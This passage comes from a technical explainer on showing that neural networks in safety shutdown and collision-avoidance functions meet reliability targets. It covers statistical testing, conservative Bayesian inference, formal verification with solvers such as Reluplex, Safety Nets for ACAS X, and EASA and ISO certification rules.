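| PFD 0.001 | SIL 3 | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| PFD 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| PFH 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 million hours (340 years) | 4.6 million hours (530 years) |
| PFH 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |

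The Chalmers gate therefore needed about 300 strangers, all refused. A low-demand function at the upper limit of SIL 1 needs only 30 demands.

Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The first figure is for the strict end of the SIL 1 band, and the second is for the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. A function at the lenient end of SIL 1 needs only 300,000 hours, and one at the strict end of SIL 4 needs 3 billion. Operators can pool hours from identical devices. A thousand cameras running the same model collect 3 million hours in about four months, but the hours count only if demands on the shutdown function occur at the normal rate.

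In the SIL 2 loop described earlier, the transmitter's hardware leaves 0.0056 of the budget. A model allotted all of this remainder would have to handle about 530 demands without a failure, or twice as many if it were allotted half.

If the model fails once during the test, the tester needs a larger n. The chance of passing now includes the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

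With p at 0.0056, n comes to about 840. The tester has to choose between the two tests in advance. Someone who plans for 530 demands, sees a failure and continues to 840 has given the model two chances to pass. A model exactly at the limit would pass this combined test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A single plant with one real demand a year would need 530 years to complete the shorter test, so developers have to stage demands, simulate them or record them at many plants.

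### Where testing runs out

For the most critical functions, such as flight control, engineers commonly require a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule above, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement had prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which is the best-known on the problem. They argued in the 1993 paper that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve, and even more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. Software may therefore meet the 10⁻⁹ target without anyone being able to show that it does.

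A Bayesian calculation leads to the same limit. If an assessor begins with no preference among failure rates and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is only 50%. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years, let alone the next hundred thousand. Analysing the software's internal structure doesn't remove the difficulty. If a system consists of redundant versions, its failure rate depends on how often they fail together, and measuring such a small probability takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

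Testing a low-demand shutdown function at SIL 1 or SIL 2 is still possible, because it needs hundreds of demands at most. Testing could even be enough for some nuclear protection targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station in Britain had a target PFD of 0.001. The hard-wired backup had a stricter target of 0.0001.

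Braband and Schäbe are more pessimistic and expect testing or operating experience to be enough only for low levels such as SIL 1. They write about railways, where many functions run continuously and the hours in the lower half of the table apply. For higher levels, they want an analytical argument based on a model of the process that generates the data. They expect this to be easier for sensor data that obey known physical laws. Pressure in a vessel follows such laws, but no comparable model exists for everything that can appear in front of a flame camera.

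### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure test leaves out whatever the assessor knew beforehand. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value of p before the test begins. Few assessors could justify one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that agrees with them.

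Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example with a required limit of 0.0001. The developers aimed for a stricter engineering goal of 0.00001, and the assessor is 75% confident that they reached it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Place the 75% at exactly 0.00001. Any lower value would make a failure-free test more likely and so give the model more credit.
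2. Place the remaining 25% just above 0.0001. A model there violates the limit, but testing is less likely to expose it than a worse one.
3. Multiply each share by its chance of passing n tests, which gives 0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n for the good model and 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^n for the bad one.
4. Divide the good model's result by the sum of the two. This is the lowest confidence in the limit that the assessor's belief allows.

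After 10,000 failure-free tests, the good model's result is 0.679 and the bad model's is 0.092, so the confidence is 88%. Confidence reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, compared with 30,000 for the zero-failure test. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because a model worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test, whereas in the Bayesian calculation the assessor assigns at least a 95% probability to the model being within the limit.

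The same method works for the model with a limit of 0.0056. Suppose the developers aimed for a miss rate of 0.001. An assessor who is 75% confident in that goal needs 400 failure-free demands, but one who is 50% confident needs 640, which is more than the 530 that the zero-failure test requires. Any reduction in the number of demands comes entirely from the prior belief, so somebody has to justify that belief.

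Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose basing it on development evidence. They equate the PFD with the network's generalisation error, which is its probability of error over all the inputs it will receive in use, and divide this error into three parts. The first is unavoidable because the task itself is ambiguous, as when two annotators disagree about an image. The second arises because the chosen type of network cannot represent the ideal decision rule, and the third because training did not find the best network of that type. Good development should bring the second and third close to zero.

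This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but it doesn't produce a number. An assessor of a conventional trip can consult long experience with similar devices. For a flame network, it is hard to say what would justify 75% rather than 50%, and in the example that choice makes a difference of 240 demands.

A plant owner may want to know how likely the model is to handle every demand during the plant's lifetime. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst-case probability, whether or not the model has failed in testing. If the assessor is 75% confident in a miss rate of at most 0.001 and the model has handled 400 demands without a failure, their formula gives at least a 97.5% chance that it will handle the next 20, which is 20 years of operation at one demand a year.

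This answer uses a different pessimistic prior from the one in the four steps. It gives the bad model a miss rate of about 0.0037, because a worse model would probably have failed during the 400 tests and a better one would be less likely to fail in the next 20. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation.

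### When the tests are not independent

All of these calculations, including the 2025 one, assume that the tests are independent. Zhao and colleagues treat single camera images as demands, which makes this assumption hard to defend. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 3,000 frames of a fire in two minutes, which is the number of demands required in the table for a PFD of 0.001. But these frames all show the same fire, in the same place and light, so if the network recognises it in one frame, it will very probably recognise it in the next.

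The tester should instead count each whole event that the safety function has to handle. For the flame camera, one demand is one fire, from ignition until the deadline for raising the alarm. Salako and Zhao allow for this by defining a test as a unit of operation, which may contain a sequence of inputs. Counting this way can also help the developer, because a network that misses a flame in half of the frames may still detect every fire in time.

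Separate fires can be correlated too. A developer may stage all of them with the same fuel at the same test site, or the scoring software may mark some failures as successes. Zhao's work with Salako showed that dependence between demands can have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues had earlier thought the effect was negligible when failures are rare, though they asked for further study.

Salako and Zhao use a model with two quantities, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a failure follows another failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second equals 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so a thousand tests give no more information than one. A system with a PFD just above 0.0001 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

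A small doubt of this kind has a large effect. Suppose the assessor in the four-step example also thinks there is a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case, if the tests are correlated, the model is bad but still passes them all. The assessor's confidence then peaks at about 90%, after about 36,000 failure-free tests, and never reaches 95%. After 100,000 tests, it has fallen to 85%.

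A longer run of successes can reduce confidence in the model because it gives the assessor more reason to suspect that the test cannot reveal failures. Even a good model with a PFD of 0.00001 has only a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 independent tests without a failure, whereas a test that cannot reveal failures produces a clean record almost every time. Part of the fall in confidence comes from the method's pessimistic assumption that the good model's PFD is exactly 0.00001, however long the run continues.

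The fall does not occur if there is some chance that the system has no faults, as Salako and Zhao show for a simple reactor protection system. An assessor who is 70% confident that the system is fault-free, and gives the same 5% probability to the tests being correlated, approaches 93% confidence and stays there. Salako and Zhao don't expect autonomous vehicle software to be fault-free, because it relies on machine learning for a complex task. The same reasoning applies to a flame network.

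They also find that a few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the tests can reveal failures. But each further failure makes the required test much longer. An easier precaution is to check that the test is hard enough, for example by confirming that a deliberately weakened copy of the network fails it.

### When the tests do not match the plant

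Braband and Schäbe's 3/n rule also requires a representative sample, in which each kind of demand appears as often as it will in use, so rare demands have few examples. In the plant described earlier, where 5% of fires start in steam, 530 representative fires include about 27 in steam. If the model detects all 27, the tester can claim only that it misses fewer than about one steam fire in nine. The overall claim still holds for that plant, but it may not hold for the plant where 40% of fires start in steam.

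A developer who wants a claim for both plants can test each condition separately. If the model handles 530 fires in clear air and another 530 in steam, the limit of 0.0056 holds for any mixture of the two. However, the number of test fires grows with the number of conditions. Six conditions at four levels each give 4,096 combinations, which would require about 2.2 million fires, so in practice the developer has to group conditions together.

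Braband and Schäbe discuss several ways to enlarge a sample. Resampling adds almost nothing because it repeats the same cases. Simulation can add new cases if the simulator is realistic enough. Developers can also cut recorded sensor sequences into pieces and combine them into new objects. To collect real data, Braband and Schäbe suggest running the model alongside an existing system without letting the model decide anything. They consider statistical testing feasible, especially where equipment can collect the data automatically. Equipment can record pressure and temperature this way, but real fires are too rare to provide enough data.

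The mixture of demands can also change after the test. A plant may install a steam line near the camera or switch to a fuel that burns with a paler flame. Braband and Schäbe require that the operating environment does not change, which is hard to meet in a plant that runs for 20 years. A weaker requirement is to record how often each condition occurs and recalculate the miss rate when the proportions shift, but this works only for conditions that the developer has tested separately. Seasonal changes are also a problem, because the two-quantity model of correlation cannot represent periods in which difficult demands become more common.

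### What happens to the record after retraining

A test record counts only for the software version that produced it. If nuclear protection software fails during acceptance testing, engineers typically take it offline, correct it and start again with a new sequence of demands. So if a learned model fails at demand 500 of 530, the developer has to repair it and can no longer count the 500 demands already run.

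Restarting the test with the same fires would not be enough. If the developer has added the missed fire to the training data, success on that fire shows only that the training worked. Using new demands avoids this problem, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of passing by luck. Suppose that a developer trains ten versions one after another, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and tests each on new demands at 95% confidence. The chance that at least one passes is 40%. An assessor therefore needs to know about the versions that failed.

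Part of the old model's record may still count after retraining. Salako and Zhao describe extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that let an assessor use evidence that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. But to support that claim for a retrained model, the developer would have to repeat the tests under all the old conditions, which is most of the work the argument was supposed to save.

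An operator can avoid a gap by leaving the frozen model in control while the retrained model processes the same live inputs with no control over the shutdown. This builds an operating record for the retrained model before it takes over. With one demand a year, though, completing that record within the model's useful life would require a large fleet of plants or a programme of staged fires.

### Whether a model can have a failure rate at all

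The methods above assume that a model has a failure probability that can be estimated. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes two safety standards that conflict with this assumption for software in general. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E states that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". According to DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* still uses target failure rates as a rough guide, because designers need to know the order of magnitude they are aiming for.

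Others want to treat models much more like hardware. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies the failure rate and the mean time between failures to AI systems. In Germany, the safety engineer Henrik Putzer has proposed an AI failure rate, λ_AI, modelled on the hazard rates used in functional safety.

Aviation specialists are also divided. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2023) reported that the question had become controversial in the joint American and European group writing the industry's standard for machine learning. The group had split along the same lines as in the older debate about conventional software. A concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepted failure rates for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted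 the agency's position that software has none.

Braband and Schäbe object to Putzer's λ_AI because he doesn't define it precisely. They accept the use of numbers, and themselves give the model part of the budget for dangerous failures. They also see no obstacle to assigning a SIL. A risk analysis assigns the SIL to a function according to what happens if the function fails, and treats the control system as a black box, whether or not it contains a network. The assessor needs different rules only when judging whether the network meets that level.

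The failure rate of a learned model needs a definition, because a rate per hour is the wrong unit for a model in a low-demand loop. A transmitter corrodes whether or not the pressure rises, but a flame-detection network can miss a fire only when there is one. Its dangerous failures per hour equal the number of demands per hour multiplied by the probability of missing each one. The same network would therefore have a mean time between failures 8,760 times longer in a plant with one demand a year than in a plant with one an hour.

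Putting λ_AI into the formula PFD = λ × τ / 2 would also give a false result. The formula gives a lower PFD when proof tests are more frequent, because technicians find and repair broken transmitters sooner. A network does not wear out between tests, and restarting it does not correct its errors. Using the probability of a miss per demand, for a stated operational profile, avoids both problems. The assessor can add this probability to the PFDs of the transmitter and the valve, as in the 0.0056 example.

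Whichever unit is chosen, a network that misses a fire during validation will probably miss similar fires in use. Braband and Schäbe ask whether anyone may put a safety system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain data. The developer could exclude those data and everything close to them from the operating conditions, or insist on validation without errors. But errors may still appear in operation, so Braband and Schäbe conclude that operators will probably have to tolerate some errors, along with a certain hazard rate.

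The 840-demand test puts this into practice by accepting a model with one known miss, which is statistically sound. The conventional approach to systematic failures, however, treats the same miss as a known fault that the developer ought to remove, and an assessor could reasonably refuse the certificate until someone has at least investigated the cause.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without defining an acceptable failure rate or how to measure it. They propose using statistical testing for legal certification, in two stages. A public authority first sets a maximum failure probability and a range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer or an independent body then measures whether the failure probability stays below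 the maximum, without access to the system's weights.

Shutdown functions already have an equivalent of the first stage, as Levy and Perl point out, because a risk analysis fixes the SIL before design begins. They would add the measurement, using two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA creates many slightly disturbed copies of one image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a disturbance would produce an error. gRoMA repeats this for many images of one category and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true one.

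For a shutdown function, gRoMA's most serious weakness is that it starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. For the flame camera, it would therefore estimate how often glare or noise makes the network lose a fire that it had detected. It would exclude fires that the network misses from the start, so the certificate could show an excellent result even if the network misses 1 in 25 fires through steam.

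The bell curve is hard to verify at small probabilities. An error probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a value six standard deviations from the mean, but a few thousand disturbed copies mostly show the curve's shape near its centre. A set of values can therefore pass the test for a bell curve and still produce extreme cases far more often than the curve predicts. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the formal guarantee does not hold if the values do not follow the curve.

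They support the method with comparisons against exact counts. For small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test on language models with typing errors, the estimates differed from the truth by up to 0.17 percentage points. This is good accuracy for a general measure of robustness, but an error of 0.0017 in a probability is almost a third of the 0.0056 available in the SIL 2 loop and 1.7 million times the 10⁻⁹ target that Levy and Perl use.

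Hoeffding's inequality requires a very large test sample. Levy and Perl note that it lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the size for 10⁻⁹. At 99% confidence, the sample would be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the measured error is zero. A computer processing a million images a second would need over 70,000 years to test them all. For the limit of 0.0056 at 95% confidence, the inequality requires about 48,000 images, compared with 530 demands in the zero-failure test.

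Their case study, an automatic emergency brake for cars, illustrates the procedure but contains no measured results. It also mixes units, because the procedure compares a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation with a probability of error per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every error were independent and dangerous, a network that just met the limit would fail about once in 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the target rate.

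The proposal has practical merits. The limit is public and fixed before the test, an outsider can repeat the measurement, and Levy and Perl require a new certificate after every material update. But gRoMA measures robustness, and Zhao and colleagues had already warned that evidence of robustness around individual inputs cannot by itself justify a safety claim for a whole system. They use such evidence to support the assessor's prior confidence, before testing on real demands begins. A gRoMA result for the flame camera could help justify the 75% in the earlier example, but the camera would still have to detect 400 fires.

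## Checking small networks exhaustively or by proof

The developer of a flame camera has to test a sample of fires because nobody can show the camera every possible one. But if a network reads only a few numbers, and the right output is known for every combination of them, a computer can check them all. The developer then needs neither a confidence level nor an operational profile. Researchers have studied this case most closely in aircraft collision avoidance.

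### A decision table too large for the aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the intended successor to TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a situation that develops step by step, partly by chance and partly through decisions. They solve the model in advance and store a score for every possible advisory in a table, for each combination of distance, direction, speed and other quantities. The aircraft's computer issues the advisory with the highest score.

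The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, estimates that even a heavily thinned version needs at least 4 GiB of memory. A current flight management computer has 512 MB. Since 2016, researchers have therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

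This task is unusual for machine learning because the developer already has the right answer for every input in the table. Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for training, validation and testing. That would be a serious mistake for a flame camera, but here the goal is to memorise the data. The network compresses the table imperfectly, though, and a wrong advisory could steer an aircraft towards the intruder.

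### Proving a property with a solver

One way to look for such errors is to try to prove that the network has a required property over a whole region of inputs. Each node in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs, then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network's other operations are all linear.

Take a toy network that reads a pressure P in bar and has two nodes:

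a = max(0, P − 8)

b = max(0, P − 12)

It orders a trip if a − 1.5b is greater than 1. An engineer wants to prove that it trips at every pressure from 10 to 20 bar. The solver looks for a counterexample, a pressure in that range with a score of 1 or less. P − 8 is positive throughout the range, so a is simply P − 8, but b has two cases:

- From 10 to 12 bar, b is 0 and the score is P − 8, which is at least 2. There is no counterexample.
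- From 12 to 20 bar, b is P − 12 and the score is 10 − 0.5P. This falls to 1 at 18 bar, so the solver returns a counterexample such as 19 bar.

The network trips correctly at 10, 12, 14 and 16 bar, so a tester who tried only those pressures would have missed the fault. If training had produced a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the score in the second case would be 0.5P − 2, which is at least 4. The solver would then find no counterexample in either case, which would prove the property for every pressure in the range.

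Each ReLU that can be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases. Thirty of them give about a billion cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on solver-based verification.

Guy Katz and colleagues reduced the problem with *Reluplex* (2017). It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Reluplex starts with the linear equations, which it can solve quickly, and temporarily lets a node's input and output disagree. It then repairs the disagreements, splitting a node into its two cases only when it has to. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many problems need no splitting. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that the method is sound and complete, which means that its proofs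 are valid and, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. However, the software uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so an assessor would also want evidence that rounding has not affected a proof.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS X networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. The worst-case running time is still exponential because the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons but give no measurement to support it. The number of neurons is only a rough guide because running time also depends on the input region being checked. In a narrow region, the inputs to most neurons stay on one side of zero, so those neurons never need to be split into separate cases.

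Counting exactly what share of inputs violates a property is harder than finding out whether any do. Levy and Perl check RoMA against exact counts, but the counting hit a 24-hour limit on networks only slightly larger than the 300-neuron ones.

Other verifiers scale better because they calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If the whole range is safe, the property holds, but if part of it is unsafe, the property may still hold, because the calculated range can be wider than the range of actual outputs. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verifiers for collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both complete and scalable.

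Even a complete solver proves only the properties that someone has written down. A network could satisfy all ten ACAS X properties and still give a wrong advisory in a situation that none of them covers.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues are stricter and require the system's output to match the original table at every grid point (every combination of input values in that table). Their Safety Net does this by combining neural networks with a lookup table. After training, a program runs the networks on every grid point and, wherever they give the wrong answer, stores the input and the correct advisory in the lookup table. In flight, the computer searches the lookup table first and uses a network only if it finds no entry.

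They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems: HCAS, which issues turn advisories, and VCAS, which issues climb and descent advisories.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
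| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks in the study get at least 97% of the data right, but the method doesn't require them to reach that figure. A less accurate network would need a larger lookup table, but the combined system would give the same advisories. The best network for the Chalmers access gate was also 97% accurate, but its developers could not list the inputs it got wrong. The VCAS lookup table lists the inputs that the VCAS networks get wrong, and has about 800,000 entries.

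In the SIL 2 loop described earlier, a model checked this way would make no errors at the grid points, so the designer could allot all of the 0.0056 left after the transmitter's share to the logic solver and the valve. A Safety Net is also easier to justify as class I under TR 5469 than most networks, although nobody can interpret its weights.

At the scale of HCAS and VCAS, the Safety Nets save little or no memory. The HCAS Safety Net is about 860 times smaller than the 4 GiB table for ACAS X, and the VCAS one about 18 times smaller, but HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X. A plain table of their advisories, with one byte for each grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the Safety Nets use. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB.

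They would be more useful for the full system, but HCAS and VCAS cover much less than it does. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to about 1,000. It also stops at a range of 56,000 feet instead of about 85,000, and has no vertical dimension. VCAS covers climb and descent rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard. By the study's estimate, a full grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each horizontal network, up from 53,792, and 130 million for each vertical one, up from 4 million.

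If the full horizontal system also used 40 networks and they were still wrong on 0.35% of points, the lookup table would have about 170 million entries. Even in the compact format, at 13 bytes each, they would take up 2.2 GB, more than four times the flight computer's memory. The networks would have to be considerably more accurate for the table to fit. Christensen and colleagues therefore present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified ACAS X.

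### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The Safety Net therefore rounds each measurement to the nearest grid value before it searches the lookup table or runs a network, so the networks receive only inputs that the sweep covered.

Bearings in the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can misplace an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, which is about 1,000 feet to one side at a distance of 13,000 feet. The original system interpolates its table scores between neighbouring grid points instead of rounding, so a Safety Net can give a different advisory even though its networks never cause an uncorrected error. Engineers would have to check, for example by simulating encounters, that the rounded advisories still keep the aircraft apart.

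An earlier version by Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) covered the inputs between the points. They divided the input space into boxes with edges at the table's grid values. For each box, a verifier checked whether the network could give an advisory inconsistent with the table anywhere inside. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast approximate tool, on every box, then used slower solvers, including Reluplex, where DeepPoly was inconclusive. Any box without a proof went into the lookup table.

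The proof by Damour and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee than a sweep of grid points, but for a much smaller problem. They fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only the moment of closest approach, which still produced 304,000 boxes. The sweep covers times up to 60 seconds before closest approach for HCAS and 40 seconds for VCAS. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, checking every point would take less than a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues leave proofs over continuous regions to future work.

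### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a method called learning assurance for assessing learned components. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes EASA's definition, under which the developer takes planned steps to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, so that the model meets its requirements and works on new data.

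Conventional aviation development follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from system requirements to code, then back up through tests at each level. EASA's process adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In the first half of the W, the developer prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it. In the second half, the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again.

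EASA's guidance sets numbered objectives for these steps. The table lists five that Christensen and colleagues match to the Safety Net, along with gaps that an assessor could still raise.

| EASA objective | Evidence from the Safety Net | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the model's error on new data (LM-04) | Zero error at every grid point | Differences from the original system between grid points |
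| Verification of the trained model against its requirements (LM-10) | Comparison with the table at every grid point | Errors in the table itself |
| Verification of the installed model (IMP-11) | The same sweep | The study used a workstation, so the sweep needs repeating on the aircraft's computer |
| Stability (LM-12) | Coverage of all edge cases on the grid | Small measurement errors that change which grid point is nearest |
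| Robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) | Range checks that detect inputs outside the operating conditions | What the aircraft should do after such an input |

The Safety Net helps most with the first objective. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the usual theoretical limits on error are often too loose to be useful for large networks. A complete sweep replaces them with an exact result. A newer draft of the guidance splits this objective in two, and the sweep satisfies only the half that concerns verification after training. The researchers did the mapping to EASA's objectives themselves, and EASA has not approved a system on this basis.

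### Where the aviation rules stand

None of this is binding yet. The objectives in the table come from EASA's 2024 concept paper, which EASA describes as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still refer to the paper in individual certification projects. The newer draft, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and more automated systems. Consultation on it closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026).

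The formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The industry standard is also late. A joint group from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. The group's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), show that in August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026. The group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting material should follow in June 2027.

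Aviation grades components by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of the new standard will cover only levels C and D, with no agreement yet on A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept learned components at A or B either. A collision avoidance network could therefore fall outside the rules despite unusually strong evidence, if the safety assessment places it at level A or B.

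Networks that act automatically face a further obstacle. EASA also classifies AI systems by how much they leave people to do. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement at the time. Collision advisories fit level 1 as long as the pilot decides whether to follow them, but a network that closed a valve by itself would be level 2 or 3. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or the lower half of level 3 before 2035.

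The American regulator, the FAA, prefers to begin with individual projects. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance at level D for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. This network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so, as with ACAS X, the developer can calculate the right answer for any input. The FAA's main concern about the new standard is that it focuses more on the development process than on evaluating the finished model.

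### Which shutdown functions qualify

A shutdown function that reads a few pressures and temperatures is in some ways easier to check than ACAS X, because its grid need not leave gaps. Many controllers convert an analogue reading into one of 4,096 digital levels. If the network receives only these levels, a sweep can cover every possible input. At the speed measured for HCAS, a single processor would need about six minutes for two such inputs and 16 days for three. Four inputs would take about 180 years, so the engineer would need a coarser grid or a solver.

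The sweep also needs a right answer for every combination of inputs. For a runaway reaction, engineers might calculate the answers from a chemical simulation, but they could then install a table of those answers instead of a network. At one byte per combination, a table for two inputs takes only 16 MiB, so there is no obvious reason to use a network. A table for three inputs takes 64 GiB, so a network might be worthwhile. The sweep is therefore most useful in the narrow range of cases where the table is too large to install but small enough to check.

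If the network has learned from plant records instead, nobody has the complete table. A solver can still prove individual properties, such as "always trip above 10 bar, whatever the temperature and flow" or "a rise in pressure never cancels a trip". Checking the second would have exposed the fault in the toy network. These proofs rule out some dangerous errors, although a separate conventional pressure trip could enforce the first property without proof. The developer still needs the statistical tests to estimate how often the network misses a runaway reaction below 10 bar.

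Even a small camera image has far too many possible versions to check exhaustively, and no table lists which combinations of pixels show a fire. A solver could prove that the network still detects the fire in one particular image after any brightness change of up to 2%. To prove that it detects every fire behind steam, somebody would first have to define mathematically which images show a fire behind steam.

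A proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose the reaction simulation assumes clean cooling pipes and gives a trip temperature of 180 °C, but the real reactor has scale in its pipes and needs to trip at 165 °C. A sweep would confirm that the network matches the simulation perfectly. If imperfect training happened to make the network trip at 170 °C, the Safety Net would record the early trips as errors and replace them with the simulation's answers, making the plant less safe than with the uncorrected network. Only checking the simulation against the real reactor would reveal the mistake, as with a conventional trip that has the wrong setpoint.

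## Performance limitations of models that are working as built

The reactor network with the wrong trip temperature does what its developers specified. A camera system that misses a worker in fog can also have no broken parts or programming errors. The hardware calculation includes neither danger, so standards writers had to create another category for them.

### Why a person missed in fog is not a broken part

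Suppose a camera covers the area around a loading crane, and a network stops the crane when it detects a person there. In thick fog, the network misses a person, although the camera accurately captures the fog and the processor makes no arithmetic errors. A proof test would find nothing to repair, and a new camera of the same type would do no better. The miss therefore adds nothing to λ, the hardware failure rate in the PFD formula.

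The miss is closer to a systematic failure, but reviewers and testers usually look for such failures by comparing the product with its specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers only faults that make a system deviate from its intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that remain when a system has no such faults.

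In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use potholes to show what an ISO 26262 analysis can miss. If nobody has written a requirement for the car to slow down on bad roads, the analysis finds no malfunction when the car hits a pothole at full speed. They also object that the standard expects developers to resolve every error they find. Developers can improve a pedestrian detector, but they can't be certain it will detect every pedestrian within 50 metres in every combination of conditions.

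### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" for the underlying shortcoming. It can lie in the specification, as with the reactor's trip temperature, or in what the equipment is able to do, as with the camera in fog. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a car's front radar as another example of a performance insufficiency. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality".)

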